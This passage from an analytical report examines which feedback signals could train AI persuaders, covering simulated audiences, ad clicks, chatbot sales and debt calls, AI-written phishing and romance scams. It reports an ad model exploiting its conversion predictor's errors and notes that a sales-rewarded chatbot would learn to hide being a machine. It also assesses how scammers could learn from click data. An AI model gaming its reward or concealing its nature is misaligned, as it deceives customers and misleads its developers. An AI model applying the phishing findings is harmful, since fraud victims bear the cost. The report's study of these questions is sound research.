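The rise in deceptive marketing, from about 23 flagged pitches out of 1,024 to 27, is too small to rely on. An automated checker went over each set of pitches three times, and its count for the untrained model alone ranged from 18 to 26. The rise in disinformation on social media is much clearer for Qwen, from about 17 posts to 49, but Llama's posts became more accurate by the same measure. The checker counts any number that isn't in the source as disinformation, so it flags an invented death toll but would also flag a true figure that the model remembered.

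El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and deceptive marketing still rose, by 19% and 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore uneven, and which harms appear depends partly on the audience. Still, one would expect a reward that counts only approval to reduce honesty somewhat, and accuracy also often fell in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people.

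### Whether the gains carry over to people

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. They recruited 40 participants, kept the 38 who passed attention checks, and asked each of them which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy a product, for about 25 products. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience.

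This is the best evidence that such training transfers, but the test was small. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair. If two people's choices on the same pair correlated at 0.2, the result would no longer be statistically significant. Participants only stated a preference between two descriptions and spent no money. The test covered only the sales task, where a pitch may need little more than vivid copy to do better.

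The agreement probably doesn't come from accurate simulation of shoppers either, since El and Zou's published sample characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. It seems more likely that GPT-4o-mini's preferences in advertising copy overlap with people's in some general ways.

Direct comparisons on opinions are much less favourable to simulated listeners. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income. Participants gave each view on a five-point scale, read three comments from r/ChangeMyView, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then played each participant, using that person's starting view, demographics and personality traits.

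The simulated participants changed their minds more often than the real ones, but in smaller steps, and they gave too many neutral answers. On average, their final views were 0.64 to 0.90 points away from the real person's, depending on the model. When the models also had to predict the starting views, none of the six matched people's final views. Removing the demographics and personality traits made no consistent difference, which suggests that a detailed persona adds less realism than it seems to.

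The models' rankings of the comments had almost no relation to the participants' rankings, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. The models therefore can't predict which arguments an individual will find more convincing, which is information a persuader needs in training. The result leaves open how well they could predict an average over many people, because the participants also disagreed with each other. If different things convince different people, even a perfect forecast of the average ranking would correlate weakly with any one person's.

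Chen and colleagues had eight models play the part of real posters on r/ChangeMyView and judge whether a reply had changed their view, then compared the answers with the posters' own verdicts. Half the replies had earned a delta, which posters award when a reply changes their view, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did best. The test didn't have other people make the same judgments, so it is unclear how much better a human stranger would do. Old forum posts may also be in the models' training data, which could have raised their accuracy.

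Some of the errors were systematic, which matters more for training than random errors. Posters favoured replies with new vocabulary, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post's wording. A persuader trained against these models could learn to repeat people's wording, which would probably make it less convincing. The errors also depended on how the task was worded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many failed replies when it played the poster, and rejected many successful ones when it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer. All eight models shifted in the same direction between the two versions.

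Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people. This weakens the evidence from Cheng and You's experiment, because a small model that learns to persuade Llama and then does well with Mistral and Qwen may have learned something about language models in general rather than about people.

The strongest evidence for simulation concerns average effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at about 0.85 to 0.94 with the effects on real participants. If that accuracy held for persuasive messages, a developer could skip most live testing.

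The correlation between predicted and measured effects would probably be lower for the comparisons that training requires. The 70 experiments covered many kinds of intervention, and large differences are easier to predict than small ones. If the correlation is 0.85 across a wide range of effects, and a developer then compares messages whose effects vary only a fifth as much, it falls to about 0.3, assuming the prediction errors stay the same size.

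Simulated judges are cheap to run, so they can make up for some of this by scoring more candidates, but the gain grows slowly. By the selection formula from the first section, going from 12 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles it. A simulated judge with half the accuracy of a reward model trained on people would therefore need about 1,000 candidates to match what that model achieves with 12.

Gausen, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly argues in her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that conversations with simulated users are valuable for regularly checking whether a model tries to influence people. But she says they can't measure its effect on people, which depends on who the listener is, what they already believed and how long they talk. She regards randomized trials with human participants as the gold standard for measuring that effect.

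### How the substitutes score as feedback

| Property | Forum records | Simulated persuadees |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate for old replies, but new ones need a live poster or a reward model | Seconds |
| Cost per label | Almost nothing, though the supply is limited | Very low |
| Noise | High, since each label is one person's yes or no | Low for a fixed model and instruction |
| Validity | Real changes of mind, mixed with timing, visibility and self-selection | Good for some average effects, poor for individuals, unclear for close comparisons |
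| Resistance to gaming | Depends on the reward model that a developer trains on the records | Probably poor, since models share habits that people lack |

Simulated listeners cost far less than live participants. All of El and Zou's reported experiments took about 75 hours on a single graphics processor. Assuming a round rental price of £2 an hour, that is £150 plus fees for the GPT-4o-mini audience, compared with about £100,000 in wages for Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model.

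The cheapest way to find out whether simulated training works would be to train a persuader against simulated listeners, then compare it with the untrained version in live conversations. A little of the money saved by simulation could pay for the participants. Detecting a gain as large as the one the reward model gave the Llama models would take roughly 1,200 people per group. El and Zou's sales test made this comparison on a small scale, but Cheng and You only asked people whether the simulated listener looked realistic.

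The validity question changes if the real listener is itself a language model. El and Zou point out that people may come to use AI assistants to shop for them, so that one model reads product descriptions written by another. A seller could then train against the same model that does the buying, with feedback almost as fast and cheap as a unit test, at least until the assistant's developer updated that model.

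## Clicks and sales as signals for AI-written advertising

Advertisers don't need a simulated audience, because large platforms show ads to millions of real people, record who clicks, and often learn who buys. These labels cost nothing beyond the price of showing the ad and require no questionnaires. But advertisers want extra sales, meaning purchases that people would not have made without the ad, and clicks measure those only indirectly.

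### From an impression to an extra sale

Suppose a platform shows an ad a million times, leading to 10,000 clicks and 200 purchases. Some of those buyers would have bought without seeing the ad. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, analysed 432 experiments on Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' websites. The median campaign raised conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, by 8%. If this ad did the same, it caused only about 15 of the 200 purchases.

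| Step | When the label arrives | Count per million impressions | Needed per version to detect a 10% difference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | At once | 1,000,000 | – | The person may not have noticed the ad |
| Click | Seconds | 10,000 | 163,000 impressions | Curiosity counts as much as interest |
| Purchase after a click | Minutes to weeks | 200 | 8 million impressions | Includes people who would have bought anyway |
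| Extra purchase | After an experiment lasting weeks | About 15 | 72 million people | Too rare to measure for most ads |

The sample-size formula used earlier for attitude ratings also gives the numbers for clicks. Each impression either gets a click or doesn't, so the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average click rate. To tell a click rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1%, an advertiser needs

n ≈ 15.7 × 0.0105 × 0.9895 / 0.001² ≈ 163,000 impressions per version.

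*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives a price of $1 to $5 per thousand impressions for display ads. At that price, showing both versions costs about $330 to $1,600, so a shop that spends a few hundred dollars a month on ads could use up its budget on one comparison. For a platform, the same comparison takes a trivial amount of traffic. The live test in *Interactor* (2026), a paper on a system that writes descriptions for search ads, covered 60 million impressions, enough for about 180 such comparisons.

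Purchases are rarer than clicks, so comparing ads by purchases takes longer. Distinguishing a purchase rate of 0.020% of impressions from one of 0.022% takes about 8 million impressions per version of the ad, 50 times as many as a comparable test of click rates.

### Why extra sales are so hard to detect

Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of ad spending. Their typical retail campaign costs 14 cents per person. If half of each sale is gross profit, the campaign has to add 35 cents of sales per person to earn a 25% return. The average person spends $7 with the retailer during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot.

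With those numbers, the formula gives about 720,000 people per group to detect any effect from the ad. Telling it apart from a second ad that adds 10% more extra sales, a difference of 3.5 cents, takes a hundred times as many, or 72 million per version. Each of those people also sees dozens of ads during the campaign. Lewis and Rao report in the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), that the median confidence interval for the return on a campaign was more than 100 percentage points wide. They caution that their results may not hold for small firms or new products.

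The experiments that Johnson and colleagues collected averaged 4 million users each, yet only 53 of the 184 that measured conversions found a significant increase. A reader cited their paper under Barnes's essay as proof that advertising has tiny effects. Its 2.2 billion observations are people, counted once per experiment, not ads. An 8% increase is not small in itself, but it is small next to the normal variation in purchasing. Together, the 184 experiments leave almost no doubt that the ads worked, although most were inconclusive on their own.

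Advertisers who can't measure extra sales often use visits to their website as a proxy. Johnson and colleagues found that a 10% increase in visitors typically came with only a 5% to 7% increase in the number of people who converted. Visitors brought in by ads are less likely to buy than those who come unprompted, so a system trained on visits would be rewarded partly for attracting people who only look around. The researchers also followed 89 campaigns for four weeks afterwards. In 32% of them, the added visits shrank, which suggests that those ads had mostly brought forward visits that people would have made later.

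Online records can also miss sales. *Over 80 percent of online ad effect is on offline sales* (2017), a news report, describes an experiment in which a US clothing retailer's online ads produced most of their extra sales in shops. A model trained only on the retailer's online purchases would have learned from less than a fifth of those extra sales.

### What training on clicks has achieved

Researchers at four companies that run large advertising systems have trained models on performance data and tested them on live traffic. Their papers are *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, from Meta (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025); *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, from Alibaba (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025); *RELATE*, from the search company Baidu (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026); and *AgenticGen*, from TikTok's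 owner, ByteDance (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026).

| Company and task | Training signal | Baseline | Gain over the baseline | Gain over imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, ad text | Clicks | Model trained to imitate chosen ads | Clicks +6.7% | 6.7% |
| Alibaba, product titles | Clicks | Titles written by people | Clicks +4.8% | 3.8% |
| Baidu, search ad text | Predicted conversions | Older production model | Conversions per impression +9.2% | 3.7% |
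| ByteDance, video ads | Clicks and human quality ratings | Model trained by imitation | Clicks +2.7%, conversion rate +2.6% | The same |

The headline gains differ mostly because they are measured against different baselines. Baidu's 9.2% gain is over an old system, and a newer model trained only by imitation had already gained 5.3% over that system. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 3.7% (1.092/1.053), and the same calculation for Alibaba gives 3.8%. In all four cases, training on performance added roughly 3% to 7% beyond imitation. At Meta this meant a click rate of about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, or two more clicks per thousand impressions.

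Meta's training data came from advertisers who had run several texts with the same image and targeting. Jiang and colleagues paired the texts, marked the one with the higher click rate in each pair as better, and trained a reward model on the pairs. A reward model that predicted the click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the ad-writing model to produce texts that the reward model scored highly, and they penalized length because the texts kept getting longer.

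The trial randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to the new model or the imitation model for ten weeks in early 2024. The interval around the 6.7% gain runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Facebook's delivery system favours whichever variation does best, so some of the gain may come from having more texts to choose from rather than from better texts.

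#### Noise and delay

Even on a large platform, most single ads get too few impressions for a reliable label. Alibaba's first model, trained on 50,000 pairs of titles, beat the human-written title for only 42.1% of products. The researchers traced the problem to products with few views. A model trained on products with 100 views or fewer picked the better title of a pair 52.3% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500 views. The researchers then ran an identical copy of the test alongside the original and gave a pair full weight only if the same title won in both. The final model, trained on ten times as many pairs with weights that also favoured large gains, beat the human title for 60.2% of products.

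ByteDance set aside some of TikTok's traffic to show 12 videos per product at random, and used a video only after it had at least 1,000 impressions. That minimum is low, because a video with a 1% click rate would get 10 clicks from 1,000 impressions, give or take about 3. Luck alone would then make the best of 12 equally good videos appear to have about three times the click rate of the worst. Bu and colleagues train their reward model on this comparison of best and worst, so many of its labels may be wrong, although training on many products together should let it find patterns that recur across them.

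Bu and colleagues say they can't run reinforcement learning directly on live users because each video has to run for some time before its score is stable. Jiang and colleagues also trained only on past results, and they name continuous learning from new ads as a future step. In both systems, click data arrives in slow batches, and between batches the model trains against a reward model that gives instant scores as a proxy. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) uses data from past randomized ad tests to decide which AI-written variants should go into the next live test, without retraining the model.

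#### Gaming the prediction

Baidu's experiment shows most clearly what happens when a model trains on sales alone. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for conversions that a second model predicted, and added other rewards one at a time. The table shows scores at the same point in training.

| Rewards used | Predicted conversions per impression | Diversity of the texts | Correctness, relevance and compliance |
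|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| All rewards, with credit for individual words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

With the conversion reward, predicted conversions more than tripled, but the texts became repetitive and less accurate. When the researchers added rewards for diversity and accuracy, about three quarters of the predicted gain disappeared. Some of that gain was probably not real, because the model could raise its score by exploiting the predictor's mistakes. The live test covered only the final version, so it is unknown how many of the extra conversions predicted for the earlier version would have occurred.

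ByteDance guards against a similar problem with a second reward model, trained on human judgments, that gives lower scores to clickbait and visual faults. Clickbait is designed to get clicks, so a click signal can't penalize it.

### AI against human copywriters

Of the four experiments, only Alibaba's compares AI-written text directly with text written by people. Titles from a model that was only prompted to write them got 9.8% fewer clicks than the human-written ones. After training on clicks, the model's titles got 4.8% more in a two-week test on a million new products. Chen and colleagues report a smaller gain of 1.1% since the system went live across the platform, and 1.0% more revenue per thousand impressions.

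This is good evidence that performance data can take a model from worse than people to slightly better than people at a narrow task. But the Alibaba researchers describe the sellers' titles as often stuffed with keywords and hard to read, so beating them is much easier than beating an agency's best copywriter.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) showed people one human-made and one AI-made ad side by side and asked which they preferred, which measures taste rather than what people do when an ad interrupts them. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) ran 2,000 ads made by pairs of people or by a person working with an AI, and recorded real clicks. But the platform's algorithm chose who saw each ad, and the researchers describe their estimates as conditional on that algorithm. One ad may get more clicks than another because its words are better or because the algorithm found it a more receptive audience.

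The platforms' own claims are more modest than much of the talk about automated advertising. Alibaba's researchers say that text from language models is not guaranteed to get more clicks than human text. Meta's researchers call clicks a stand-in for conversions, which advertisers want more but which are too sparse and noisy to train on. They consider 6.7% a substantial gain because even small improvements are hard to find on a mature advertising platform. Advertisers using Meta's tool can ignore the AI's suggestions, edit them, or use them alongside the original text.

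These companies profit from the systems they test and have less reason to publish failures. Their measures of success also don't always match the advertisers'. *Interactor* reports 0.74% more ad revenue (interval 0.13% to 1.40%), but that is money advertisers paid to the platform and doesn't show whether they sold more.

### Whether better ads only find willing buyers

A common objection is that ad optimization mostly finds people who were about to buy, rather than persuading anybody. Lewis and Rao show how easily targeting can be mistaken for persuasion. If an ad costs half a cent to show and a sale earns $30, the ad breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000. If the platform targets people who were already more likely to buy, comparing them with everyone else credits the ad with purchases it didn't cause. In their example, this false credit is 600 times the real effect.

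They describe the targeted people as having a 10% higher purchase probability, but the factor of 600 follows only if that means ten percentage points, which is a large difference. If 2% of people would buy anyway and the targeted group is 10% more likely to, at 2.2%, the false credit is 12 times the real effect, which is still enough to make the comparison useless. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2013), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, make a related criticism of attribution models, which divide the credit for a sale among the ads a buyer saw and so assume that the ads caused it.

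Much reported advertising success comes from people who were already willing to buy, but this is less of a problem when comparing two texts. When a platform shows 12 videos at random to the same kind of people, as ByteDance did, each video reaches roughly the same number of willing buyers, so a difference in clicks has to come from the videos.

Even when two texts go to similar audiences, one can get more clicks and recorded purchases without producing any extra sales. Suppose the platform counts only purchases that follow a click, and one text names the brand prominently. People who had already decided to buy that brand click on the ad instead of typing in the web address, so the platform credits the ad with their purchases. To detect this, the platform has to compare all purchases by people shown the ad, including those who never clicked, with purchases in a group that saw no ad, which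 requires the enormous samples that Lewis and Rao calculated.

A system can learn from clicks which wording draws people in, but how much of that skill involves changing people's decisions remains mostly unmeasured. A gain of a few percent in clicks is therefore weak evidence for forecasting how well AI can talk someone into something they didn't want.

### Selling and collecting debts by conversation

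A phone call that ends in a purchase or payment by one identifiable person is a much more direct sign of a changed decision than a click. Success is also more common. If 20% of sales calls succeed, distinguishing that rate from 22% takes about 6,500 calls per version, a small fraction of the impressions needed to compare two ads by their clicks. However, each call costs more than an impression and takes minutes of someone's time.

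In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from a chatbot or from human workers. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. The script was otherwise the same, so most of the chatbot's success depended on what customers believed about the caller. A system rewarded only for sales would learn to hide that it was a machine if it had the choice.

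Debt collection is a harder test because paying costs the listener money and brings little immediate reward. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans, partly through a randomized experiment. The AI callers collected substantially less than human callers. Handing the calls over to people six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

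Choi and colleagues suggest that promises made to a machine may feel less binding. If so, a promise to pay is the quickest signal from a collection call but a misleading one, because it comes within minutes and the money may never arrive. The lender records every payment, so it eventually learns who paid. Debt collection is therefore one of the few kinds of persuasion where a developer could train on an outcome that costs the listener money, is recorded exactly, and is almost the same as what the persuader wants. The remaining noise comes from borrowers who would have paid without a call, and a lender can measure their share by not calling a random group for a few days.

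## Phishing clicks and scam payments as signals

Scammers can see exactly who paid, so success at social engineering looks easier to check than success at persuasion, where someone has to interpret a rating scale.

Scammers can also attribute nearly every success to the scam without a control group, because almost nobody types a password into a fake login page unless a message led them there. Advertisers have a harder time measuring their effect because some of their customers would have bought anyway.

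Clicks are the easiest outcome to record, but most scammers want payments. A payment may cost the recipient their savings, while a click costs them nothing at the time. Researchers have compared AI with people mostly on clicks, partly because they can't ethically take participants' money.

### Clicks on AI-written emails

Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender, and spear phishing tailors the email to one recipient. For *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people, recruited around universities, to four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for control emails based on ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI wrote and sent by itself, and 56% for AI emails that people had checked and sometimes edited.

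The tailored emails clearly beat the control, but with about 25 people per group, the experiment can't rank the other three groups. The rate was 54% with full automation and 56% with human help, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 25 points in favour of full automation to 29 points in favour of human help. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take about 9,700 people per group.

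The comparison with experts has other weaknesses. The AI had a profile of each recipient, while the experts wrote one email meant to suit many research interests. A formatting error affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. That difference may be chance, but excluding the affected emails would lower the experts' click rate from 54% to 38%. Participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they may have trusted a relevant message more than they otherwise would.

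A much larger experiment found that personalized phishing emails written by a human expert got clicks more often than AI-personalized ones. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university. The university had warned staff a week earlier that a training exercise was coming. AI-personalized emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, against 3.7% for a generic AI email and 4.1% for a generic human one. A researcher with phishing expertise also wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, and 24 of the 99 that arrived got a click (24.2%, interval 17% to 34%).

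In Czybik and colleagues' study, personalizing phishing emails somewhat less than doubled the click rate among employees with public information online. Czybik and colleagues say it almost tripled the rate, but only these employees could receive personalized emails, and most people who received generic ones had no such information. The 600 employees who had public information but got a generic email clicked about 5.9% of the time.

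The two experiments had different results on whether AI matches a skilled person, perhaps partly because they used different models. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model. Czybik and colleagues ran open models on their own hardware and made little effort to optimize them, so they regard their AI result as a lower bound. Neither experiment tested a model from 2026.

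#### Hoxhunt's running comparison

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared phishing by AI with phishing by its own experts since 2023. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* reports that the AI was 31% less effective than the experts in 2023, 10% less effective in 2024 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) gives the click rates behind those percentages.

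| Test | AI | Hoxhunt's experts | AI relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | −31% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | about −10% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | +24% |

The AI overtook the experts because their click rate fell by almost half, while its own fell slightly. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) describes this as a 55% improvement in AI's performance relative to humans, a figure that adds the AI's initial 31% deficit to its final 24% lead.

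SecurityBuzz's *AI Phishing Agents Now Outsmart Human Red Teams* reports that the tests also changed, from a single instruction to a chatbot in 2023 to an AI agent that Hoxhunt kept refining in later rounds. Recipients may have grown warier over those two years, in which case the AI's emails had to improve just to keep the same click rate. The published rates can't distinguish this from a decline in the quality of the experts' emails.

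Detecting the final gap reliably takes about 13,700 emails in each group. Hoxhunt says the whole comparison used more than 50,000 simulations, so the result may well be sound, but the company sells protection against AI phishing and has an interest in announcing it. Hoxhunt says its AI still beat its experts at getting clicks in 2026.

In these experiments, AI emails got clicks from 54%, 10% and under 3% of recipients. Most of the difference probably comes from who the recipients were and what they expected, so a click rate from one setting is weak evidence of skill in another.

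### Clicks, passwords and payments

Companies that test their own staff can record what happens after the click. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Pistachio, another training company, of a year of exercises covering 123,692 users. Construction departments had the highest rates, at 41.31% for clicks and 16.47% for entering a password. Between the sixth and twelfth months of the training programmes, clicks fell by 27% and password entries by 41%, although the two stages covered partly different organizations. A system that learned only from clicks would miss much of the fall in password entries.

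People in the industry disagree about which outcome matters most. In Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026), John Wilson of the security company Fortra argues for clicks, because a single click can let in malicious software even if nobody enters a password. A click is therefore close to the goal of an attacker who wants to infect a computer, but it is an early step for a fraudster who wants money.

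Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a phishing click leads to money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online businesses, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. In their model, automated phishing loses about $11 an hour at the lowest rate and earns about $310 an hour at the highest, after paying for the phisher's time at US wages. The click rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the fraud is profitable.

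The next table applies the sample-size formula from the advertising section to a hypothetical case. It assumes that 10% of recipients click and that, of those who click, 40% enter a password (roughly the ratio in Pistachio's construction data) and 2.35% eventually pay.

| Outcome | When the label arrives | Recipients per version to detect a 10% difference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Minutes to days | 15,000 | Costs the recipient nothing, and may be curiosity |
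| Password entered | Usually moments after the click | 39,000 | The account may have other protection |
| Payment | Days to months | 700,000 | Rare, and depends heavily on who the recipient is |

Payment is the most valid signal for a fraudster but the hardest to learn from. A developer could train on clicks instead, but more clicks may not lead to more payments, just as more ad clicks may not lead to more sales.

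### Trust built over days or months

The costliest scams depend on long contact with the victim. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar impersonation in 2025, more than about any other crime. Yet phishing is not among IC3's ten costliest categories, the tenth of which accounts for only $282 million, so the average phishing loss was below $1,500 per complaint. Investment scams led to 72,984 complaints and $8.6 billion in losses, or about $118,000 per complaint. Stolen passwords do lead to losses that the FBI counts under other headings, but the difference is still very large.

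These losses show that people can be persuaded on a large scale to act against their own interests, and in most recorded cases the persuader was apparently human. The FBI linked 22,364 complaints to AI, with losses of about $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of that to investment scams and just over $19 million to romance and confidence scams. The FBI warns that the AI figures may be too low, and many victims can't tell whether AI was involved. Reported losses also exclude victims who never come forward. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

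*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) is the most direct experiment on AI in long scams. It simulated the trust-building stage of romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals befriend or court someone for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 participants each texted with two partners, a person and an AI posing as a person. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

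Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. About ten (46%) installed the app the AI suggested, and four (18%) installed the app the human suggested. Because everyone talked with both partners, the comparison calls for a paired test, and an exact one reaches significance at the 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's suggestion also installed the AI's.

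The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people preferred. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. They also note that real scams often run for months, that participants had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and that installing an app is a much smaller request than sending money.

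*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) nevertheless cites the 46% and 18% as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and getting people to comply. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an AI can keep up a convincing friendship for a week and may do so better than lightly trained people. It doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because installing a free app does people almost no harm.

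### Whether criminals can learn from their results

Criminals have some advantages over researchers. They see real payments, ignore consent, and can send messages cheaply. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of AI personalization at about three cents per email. Some criminals already learn from their results in a crude way. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, and a minority of those asked about AI described managers sharing language model prompts that had worked before.

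A criminal service with many customers could also pool their results, much as an advertising platform learns from many advertisers. *Phishing Attacks Surge as Employee Data Is Exposed* (2026), a press release from the security company SpyCloud, describes large collections of stolen login details from platforms that sell phishing as a service. These records list successful attempts, but training a system also requires data on failed ones. SpyCloud's findings don't show that anyone trains models on such data.

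The main objections to these signals are noise and missing labels. When an email gets no response, the sender may not know whether the recipient saw through it or a filter removed it. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With filters that accurate, a system rewarded for clicks would learn partly to get past them, which is a different skill from persuading people.

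Banks and police distort the payment signal too. The FBI's recovery team froze $679 million in 2025, 58% of the money involved in the thefts it acted on. Alaska Native News' *Cryptocurrency and AI Scams Bilk Americans of Billions*, which carries an FBI announcement, says agents have warned more than 8,000 people who were in the middle of an investment scam. In those cases the scammer may have persuaded the victim, but the payment record shows a failure or a smaller payment.

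Long scams also produce few labels. Suppose a gang tries two approaches and each leads to 200 paying victims. Each count varies by about 14 by chance, so the gang could reliably detect only a difference of about 28% or more. The amounts paid would be noisier still, because they depend on how much each victim has to lose.

Credit for a payment is also hard to assign. Gressel and colleagues mapped an operation of about 300 people in which 87% of the staff made contact with victims and built trust, then handed them to senior staff who took the money. Workers also dropped people who seemed unlikely to pay. A system trained on the final payments would be rewarded partly for the senior staff's skill and partly for the earlier selection of victims.

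Criminals can therefore probably learn from clicks and passwords, which are numerous enough to make up for the noise, and much less from payments made after weeks of contact. But a gang can benefit from AI without a good training signal. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI said it was part of daily work, mainly for translation, polishing messages and drafting replies. They named cost as the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models.

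### Defenders' exercises as data

Companies that run phishing exercises probably hold the cleanest data on clicks and passwords. They choose who gets which message, confirm delivery, and can exempt the exercise from spam filters. They also see when an employee reports a message, which criminals rarely learn. Fortra's data covers 13.9 million simulated messages. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) cites a median click rate of 1.4% for email exercises, taken from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. At that rate, detecting a 10% relative difference takes about 116,000 messages per version, so Fortra's data would be enough for about 60 comparisons between two versions.

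The exercises are weaker evidence about real victims, partly because they don't measure financial losses. Czybik and colleagues' participants knew a test was coming, and employees who see the same templates repeatedly learn to recognize the exercise. Pistachio's click rates rose during the first six months of training while the exercises became harder and more frequent, so the trend reflects changes in the tests as well as in the employees. Phone exercises, where an AI could respond to what someone says, had a higher median click rate of 2%, but Verizon's team "struggled to find companies" that ran voice or text simulations.

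Published results also don't settle whether training a model on clicks makes its phishing emails more effective. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that logs clicks to improve later emails, but their experiment with 101 people didn't test whether the feedback helped, and they list fine-tuning as future work. A security-training company could test this by randomly assigning employees to emails from a model trained on past clicks or the same model without that training, then counting password entries as well as clicks. Hoxhunt's comparison comes closest to such a test, but both its AI system and the experts it was compared with changed over time.

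## Whether engagement, stated attitudes and actions move together

Advertisers and scammers record some of what people do, while most research on AI persuasion records what people say they think. A developer who trained on those stated opinions would be assuming that whatever changes opinions also changes behaviour. Chatbot companies and social media platforms collect a third kind of signal, attention and approval, through thumbs-up ratings, longer visits and return visits. If these signals rose and fell together, it would hardly matter which one a developer trained on.

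### Signatures and opinions

The most direct comparison of opinions with actions is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by several of the researchers behind the conversation experiments described earlier. Its two experiments included 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both, giving 17,950 responses. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

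The conversations raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. Better persuasion strategies probably explain only part of the difference, because the effect of one instruction used in both experiments, to give facts about the issue, also rose from about 12 points to 16.2. Newer models and different petitions may explain that rise.

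Other actions moved less. In the first experiment, people who had talked with a persuasive model gave the petition's sponsor an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about 8p. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that earned the sponsor money, although this effect depended on a single petition. When offered another charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money they had raised with the sponsor, which cost them nothing. Effects may therefore shrink as an action takes more money or effort. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because a free choice between charities moved by only 6.1 points in the second experiment.

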